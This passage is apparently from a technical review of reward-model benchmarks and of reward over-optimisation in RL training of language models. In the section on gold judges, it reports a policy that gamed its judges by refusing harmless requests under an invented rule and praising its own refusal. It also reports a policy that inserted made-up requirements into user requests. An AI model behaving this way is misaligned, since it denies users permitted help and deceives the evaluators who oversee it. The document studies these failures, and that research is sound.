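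*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 37 kinds of ordinary request and 12 kinds of harmful request. GPT-4 listed five features that a good response to each request should have and scored the answers against them. RMB tests reward models on pairs of answers and on lists, where a model passes only if it ranks the best answer above every other. The lists reveal weaknesses that don't show up in the pairs. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 66.1% of the pairs but only 29.9% of the lists.

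### RewardBench 2

For RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations with chatbots. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones. The labels come from a different source in each domain:

- **Factuality.** GPT-4o and Claude had to agree on which answer was accurate. This removed around 30% of the items.
- **Precise instructions.** A program checked constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". All four answers came from the same model, so that general quality would not decide the result.
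- **Mathematics.** A majority vote among sampled answers suggested the solution, and the team then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety.** GPT-4o applied written rules about when to refuse, and people checked the items.
- **Focus.** The bad answers respond to an altered version of the request. The team checked this method but not every item.
- **Ties.** The team wrote questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow."

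The Ties domain tests the size of score gaps as well as their order, so it can't be used on a judge that only picks a winner. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, red and green, scores of 8 and 6, and a wrong answer, brown, a score of 5. The model earns credit for scoring both correct answers above the wrong one, but it fails the second half of the test because the gap between red and green (2 points) is larger than the gap between green and brown (1 point). In training, such scores would reward a policy more for choosing red over green than for choosing green over brown.

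| Benchmark | Size | Main source of labels | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | existing datasets, with human checks | 50% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | human checks, tests, known solutions | 50% |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | votes by website visitors | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | programs | 50% on pairs |
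| RMB | over 18,000 pairs, plus lists | GPT-4 | 50% on pairs, at most 33% on lists |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | known solutions, tests | 50%, or 25% for a coin toss in each order |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | differs by domain | 25%, except in Ties |

### Scores in 2026

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared reward models on three of these benchmarks. Its own entry uses Qwen3.5, a general language model, as the judge and gives it a reusable package of evaluation instructions.

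| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, scalar, 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RM-R1, generative, 32B | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skill-RM, generative, 27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM, generative, 122B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

The highest scores in the comparison were 85.0 on RewardBench 2, 92.8 on RM-Bench and 85.2 on JudgeBench, and no single model achieved all three. An 8B scalar model from 2025, the Llama-based Skywork model, came within five or six points of the best generative model on JudgeBench and beat every generative model on RM-Bench. It is still weak on precise instructions, where it scored only 66.3% in Malik and colleagues' results, compared with 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety.

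### RMGAP and different users

All of these benchmarks give each prompt a fixed best answer, or several equally good ones. *UXBench Pro* (2026) objects that such tests mainly measure correctness and usefulness for training, and don't show whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users. *RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests a version of this by changing the request while keeping the answers the same. The researchers built each item as follows:

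1. **Four answers.** Five features describe a style: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each has five levels. A program chose four styles that lay far apart, and a pool of seven language models wrote an answer in each style.
2. **Four requests.** A language model read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that answer the only suitable one.
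3. **Rewording.** Language models paraphrased every prompt twice, which gives 12 prompts per item.
4. **Checks.** Two language models reviewed the items and a third settled disagreements. Programs verified the mathematics and code, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the data.

One item contains four requests about the meaning of "armed robbery", and each answer is right for only one of them. A terse, highly formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy answer suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

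Under this design, a reward model that applies a single standard of quality would rank the four answers in the same order whatever the user asked for. It would be right on exactly 50% of pairs and pick the best of four 25% of the time, the same as guessing. It would also rank the answers identically for all three wordings, so high consistency means little without high accuracy.

| Model and method | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
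|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four answers | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen3-235B, scores each separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four answers | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each separately | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The best models respond only partly to the request. A model that followed the request perfectly on two fifths of the prompts and applied a fixed standard to the rest would also score 70% on pairs. The large language models were far more accurate when they saw all the answers together, but their rankings were then very sensitive to wording, perhaps because four answers can be ranked in 24 ways and any small change counts as a new ranking.

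The 8B Qwen3 Skywork model scored 73.1% on chat pairs and 73.2% on safety pairs, but 65.9% on reasoning pairs. All the reasoning answers are correct, so a model that has learned to detect mistakes cannot use them to tell the answers apart. The researchers suggest that mathematics and code also allow less variation in style.

Language models wrote both the requests and the answers in *RMGAP*, so some errors may be disagreements with the model that wrote the prompt rather than with real users. The benchmark is also only in English and varies only style, not culture, background or values. Its results are good evidence that reward models adapt poorly to stated style requirements, but they don't show how the models would handle deeper disagreements between people.

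### Leaked pairs, uneven results and borrowed labels

A reward model can score highly on a benchmark because its developers trained it on the test data or tuned it to the benchmark. Tan and colleagues found accuracies as high as 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, while the best reward models they tested reached only 64% on JudgeBench. They suspect contamination because the mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. JudgeBench is also harder, so the gap alone is weak evidence of contamination. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 matched more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

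RewardBench 2 reduces the risk of test data leaking into training by using unpublished prompts, which the team checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPE may leak too, but they can replace its human votes with new ones at any time. Unpublished prompts protect a benchmark only until its release, since anyone can train on them afterwards.

Models that do well on one benchmark often do poorly on another. RM-R1 scored much higher on RM-Bench than on JudgeBench, although the rule about both orders accounts for some of the difference. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was among the leaders on RewardBench in 2024 but averaged 60.2% on RMB, where the much smaller Eurus-RM-7b averaged 68.3%. DeepSeek-GRM judged harmlessness well but checkable answers poorly. PaTaRM scored lower than a scalar model on RewardBench but higher on RM-Bench.

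Malik and colleagues' correlations seem to contradict this, but their choice of models may have inflated them. Across 17 of their reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and at 0.95 with PPE Correctness scores. Three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by training on reversed labels, and any benchmark would rank those last. Such outliers produce a high correlation even if the benchmarks disagree about which of the good models is best. All 17 models also came from similar base models and only two collections of preference data.

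Labels from language models raise a different problem, because a reward model can score well by sharing the labeller's preferences. On 200 sampled pairs per benchmark, human annotators agreed with RMB's GPT-4 labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Their agreement with RewardBench was about the same for helpfulness (74.8%) but higher for harmlessness (89.1%), where the choice is usually between refusing and complying. GPT-4o had the highest overall score on RMB, perhaps partly because it is related to GPT-4, the labeller. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) criticises an earlier legal benchmark for relying on language-model judges without human verification.

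The source of the answers affects a judge's accuracy even when the labels are objective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of JudgeBench's pairs of GPT-4o answers correctly. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude's own answers, Claude's accuracy fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o led with 53.9%. Part of the fall comes from the method, which selects questions that are hard for the model answering them. Malik and colleagues also found that scalar reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were initialised from. For this reason, most domains of RewardBench 2 mix answers from many models.

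### Whether the scores predict anything

Best-of-N is the practical use closest to these tests, and benchmark scores predict its results well. Malik and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive. The team used a weak model because stronger models got so many answers right that it hardly mattered which one was picked. The correlation may therefore be lower when the policy is already good. Zhou and colleagues found that RMB, particularly its lists, predicted Best-of-N results better than RewardBench did.

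Benchmark scores are much less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of policies trained with PPO and found a correlation of 0.55, against 0.21 for RewardBench. They compared only four reward models, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test with people of whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained policy. They had nine reward models pick preferred and rejected answers, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. PPE scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than its accuracy on checkable answers did, and its results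 in its weakest domains predicted them better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

With only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also examined 12 measures across 12 domains, and with that many candidates, some will fit nine results well by chance. DPO trained on answers the original model had written beforehand, so as the policy changed, it had little opportunity to find and exploit errors in the reward model.

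Malik and colleagues trained policies using PPO with 17 reward models. Very low scores on RewardBench 2 predicted bad policies, but above a score of about 50, a higher score brought no visible benefit. Among nine reward models that shared the policy's origins and training prompts, the one with the lowest score (49.8) produced a policy that averaged 60.2 on nine tasks, and the one with the highest (68.7) produced a policy that averaged 59.8. Three reward models built on a different version of Llama had the highest benchmark scores, between 69.4 and 72.9, but their policies averaged 54.5 to 56.4, barely better than the 54.1 of the policy before PPO.

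## Why accurate judges can train worse policies

During reinforcement learning, the policy produces more and more of the answers that the reward model overrates, so a small weakness that hardly affects accuracy on a fixed test set can come to dominate training. This is how over-optimisation starts, and it is one reason the benchmark scores in the previous section were such poor predictors of how good the PPO-trained policies would be.

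### The rise and fall of the gold score

Collecting enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation directly would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6B model from the InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model. Because the gold model defines quality in this design, they could see exactly when answers stopped improving even though the proxy score kept rising.

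The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, both with PPO and with Best-of-N. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. The gain in gold score is then

- Best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)
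- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the Best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, then falls to zero gain at d = 5. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size had little effect on the distance to the peak, which was almost the same for a 6B policy and a 1.2B policy.

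Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly. For it to fall, the proxy must go wrong in a new way. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and the policy then writes answers longer than any the proxy was trained on.

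### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a similar design to study judges that compare two short stories. The gold judge was Qwen3-32B trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes. It names the better story without writing any reasoning. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

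The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. The team used these labels to train two Qwen3 judges at each of five sizes: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judge learned by supervised fine-tuning to name the winner immediately. The reasoning judge wrote out its reasoning first and learned with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every size. At 4B, GRPO raised agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%.

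Next, the team trained policies with 0.6B to 8B parameters using online DPO. The judge compared each pair of new stories in both orders, and the program dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team sampled stories from the policy and calculated Elo ratings from the gold judge's comparisons. These ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

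| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only version in peak gold rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals only cover uncertainty about the comparisons. Each policy was trained only once, and a second run could have turned out differently.

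A separate set of ratings, which also included judges without special training, tracks 4B policies trained with 4B judges over time. The policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its own judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two judges' scales aren't comparable, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern of one rating rising as the other fell. Ratings also fluctuate this late in training, and the same policy was still at 577 at step 450. Across all eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with answer-only judges.

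The experiment doesn't show that reasoning was the cause, because the training method changed along with the format. The gold judge is also an uncertain measure of quality. It is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences for things unrelated to good writing. To check the ratings, Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with the 4B judges and 25 of 40 with the 14B judges), which is too close to even to be conclusive. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee variety. With the 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the 4B policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

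### When the gold judge is fooled too

Another experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. Their smaller Qwen3 judges scored each answer from 0 to 9, and they used GRPO to train three different policies for up to 1,200 steps with those scores as the reward.

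With answer-only judges, most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge while the gold score fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7B to 14B. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, and rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers read the answers and found that one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to deceive the gold judge. It refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal. They checked more than 100 answers, and all of them followed this strategy. The gold judge gave such answers high scores even with warnings in its instructions. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the second version of Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5. The rising gold score was therefore also a result of over-optimisation, this time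 against the gold judge, which was supposed to detect it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, policies exploited the reasoning judges just as they had exploited the answer-only ones. At 4B parameters, the two kinds of reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well (85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without, where 100 is perfect agreement), so this measure did not reveal the difference.

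In both studies, the policies with the highest gold ratings were also those whose judges worked most like the gold judge. Answer-only judges did best under an answer-only gold judge, and judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning did best under a gold judge that reasons. A policy that exploits a preference shared by both judges would get a high gold rating without writing better answers. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility, but neither study tested it.

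### Explanations for the gap

Gao and colleagues attribute the falling gold score to the policy moving away from the judge's training data, and there is some direct evidence for this. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model that ordered 76.2% of pairs correctly when the answers came from the dataset it had learned from, but only 58.7% when they came from the policy it was going to train. Raychev and colleagues' judges faced a similar change, since they learned from human-written stories but had to judge a model's. Their accuracy may have fallen too, but nobody has measured it, and the surviving records don't show how often they agreed with the gold judge on individual stories late in training. The move away from the training data also doesn't explain why reasoning judges should be affected more. One suggestion is that GRPO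 rewarded any reasoning that led to the right verdict on the training pairs, including reasoning that fails on new kinds of stories.

A second explanation is that a more accurate judge may train a worse policy if its errors all favour the same feature. Suppose one judge gets 20% of pairs wrong at random, and another gets only 10% wrong but always in favour of stories with a surprise ending. The random errors push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out. The second judge's errors all push the same way, so the policy writes more surprise endings, which gives the judge more chances to make the same mistake. Raychev and colleagues show that this is mathematically possible in DPO, because the effect of a wrong label on the policy depends on the pair it belongs to, but they lack the data to test whether it happened in their runs.

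The results of Liu, Yu and colleagues fit this explanation. When they gave a 14B answer-only judge rubrics written by the gold judge, its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, higher than that of either reasoning judge. The policies still exploited it. A policy needs only one weakness that it can exploit reliably, and a test set of ordinary answers may contain no examples of that weakness.

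### Rewards that barely vary

An accurate reward model can also train a policy too slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but in basic policy-gradient training the size of each update depends on how far the reward is from the average. A model that ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores therefore produces tiny updates.

Razin and colleagues call the spread of a reward model's scores over a policy's answers the *reward variance*. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

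Their experiments used ArmoRM as the true reward and Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They trained five reward models, varying how many of the preference pairs came from the policy. They also made a perfectly accurate but nearly flat reward by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
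|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the flat version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models even worked better than ArmoRM itself, which defined the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one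 of them deliberately flattened, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

High variance doesn't help if the scores are inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in that model's own score, but not in true reward, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly but give another's nearly the same score. This is a problem for any benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy. It matters less for Best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because only the order of the scores is used.

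GRPO avoids part of this problem by standardising the rewards within each group, so shrinking all the gaps by the same factor would leave its advantages unchanged.

Low score variance doesn't explain Raychev and colleagues' main result. Online DPO uses only which response the judge prefers, so the size of the score gap doesn't affect the policy. Low variance would also slow learning, which would make the gold rating rise slowly, but in their experiment it rose to 803 and then fell.

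### Remedies

Retraining the reward model on fresh, labelled comparisons of the current policy's answers directly addresses the shift in the data. In the table above, taking 75% of the pairs from the policy instead of none doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by about seven points, but lowered accuracy on the dataset's answers by three points. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models that were accurate only on the dataset's answers were poor at training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation.

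Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New answers aren't enough if the same unchanged judge labels them all, as it did with the new stories that Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote at every step.

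All three gold-judge studies found that larger judges help. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, larger answer-only judges led to higher peaks and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. In Raychev and colleagues' main ratings, replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised a 4B policy's peak from 1,488 to 1,719, so making the judge more than three times as large as the policy still helped. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, with a peak of 1,507 for the 8B judge and 1,451 for the 14B judge.

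Developers normally keep the version of a judge that scores best on held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy with each version. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. This is only one comparison, under one gold judge. Choosing a judge by the policy it produces also takes a lot of compute and work, since every candidate needs its own policy run and an independent evaluation of the results.

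Another option is to change what the judge learns. For example, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a better creative-writing policy by rewarding the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts.

An ensemble combines several separately trained reward models, and a cautious version uses the lowest of their scores. If an answer exploits a quirk of one model and gets scores of 9, 3 and 3, the average is 5 but the minimum is 3. In experiments that extended Gao and colleagues' design, cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles can't correct an error that all their models share, which is likely when the models are trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Sampling several critiques from one generative judge offers less protection, because every sample comes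 from the same network.

Stopping training at step 320 would have preserved the 803 points of Raychev and colleagues' 4B policy, but the training judge's ratings were still rising then. To know when to stop, developers need a second measure that differs as much as possible from the training judge. Developers relying on a gold judge of the kind that Liu, Yu and colleagues used would have continued training.

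The amount of preference data gives a rough guide to how far a policy can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70B gold model, and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They derived, and largely confirmed, that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

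√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Extra data raises this limit very slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons increase √log M by only about 40%. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted the results almost as well as its square root. Aouad and colleagues also tested only the selection and reweighting of existing answers, not a trained policy.

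A KL divergence penalty offers limited protection against over-optimization. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, with no improvement at any given KL distance from the initial policy. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, it didn't stop policies from exploiting answer-only judges. Constraining the policy too tightly also hurts performance. When Raychev and colleagues varied β, the DPO loss parameter that controls how far the policy may move, the loosest setting (0.002) reached a peak gold rating of 1,122, while the tightest (0.1) stayed below 400.

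### Pointwise and pairwise judges under pressure

Several teams have claimed that one format resists exploitation better than the other. Xu and colleagues attribute their method's gains in reasoning to comparing each answer with a reference, which they believe stops the policy from chasing irrelevant details. They used a very small KL penalty because they saw no sign of exploitation. But their comparison of methods changed several things at once, and they had no gold score to reveal a hidden decline. Hu and colleagues instead blame pairwise judging for much of the gap between benchmark scores and training results. Their argument is mainly about the computation needed to compare every pair, and their own training runs included only pointwise judges.

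A smaller experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test. They trained answer-only and reasoning judges from Qwen3 8B to compare two answers, using the same gold judge and data source as for their pointwise judges. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the other answers in its GRPO group. The pairwise judges were accurate, agreeing with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it.

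The results followed the pointwise pattern. The policy exploited the answer-only judge, and its gold results collapsed. With the reasoning judge, the gold results rose, again because the policy had learned to deceive. One trick that works especially well in comparisons was to add invented requirements to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, and the policy's answer met them while the competing answer didn't.

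This experiment therefore gives no reason to think either format is safer. It can't rule out a modest difference, because the team measured the pointwise policies by their gold scores and the pairwise policy by its win rate against GPT-4o, so the two declines aren't directly comparable. Training with the pairwise judge also took about six times as long, which limited the team to one pairwise policy.
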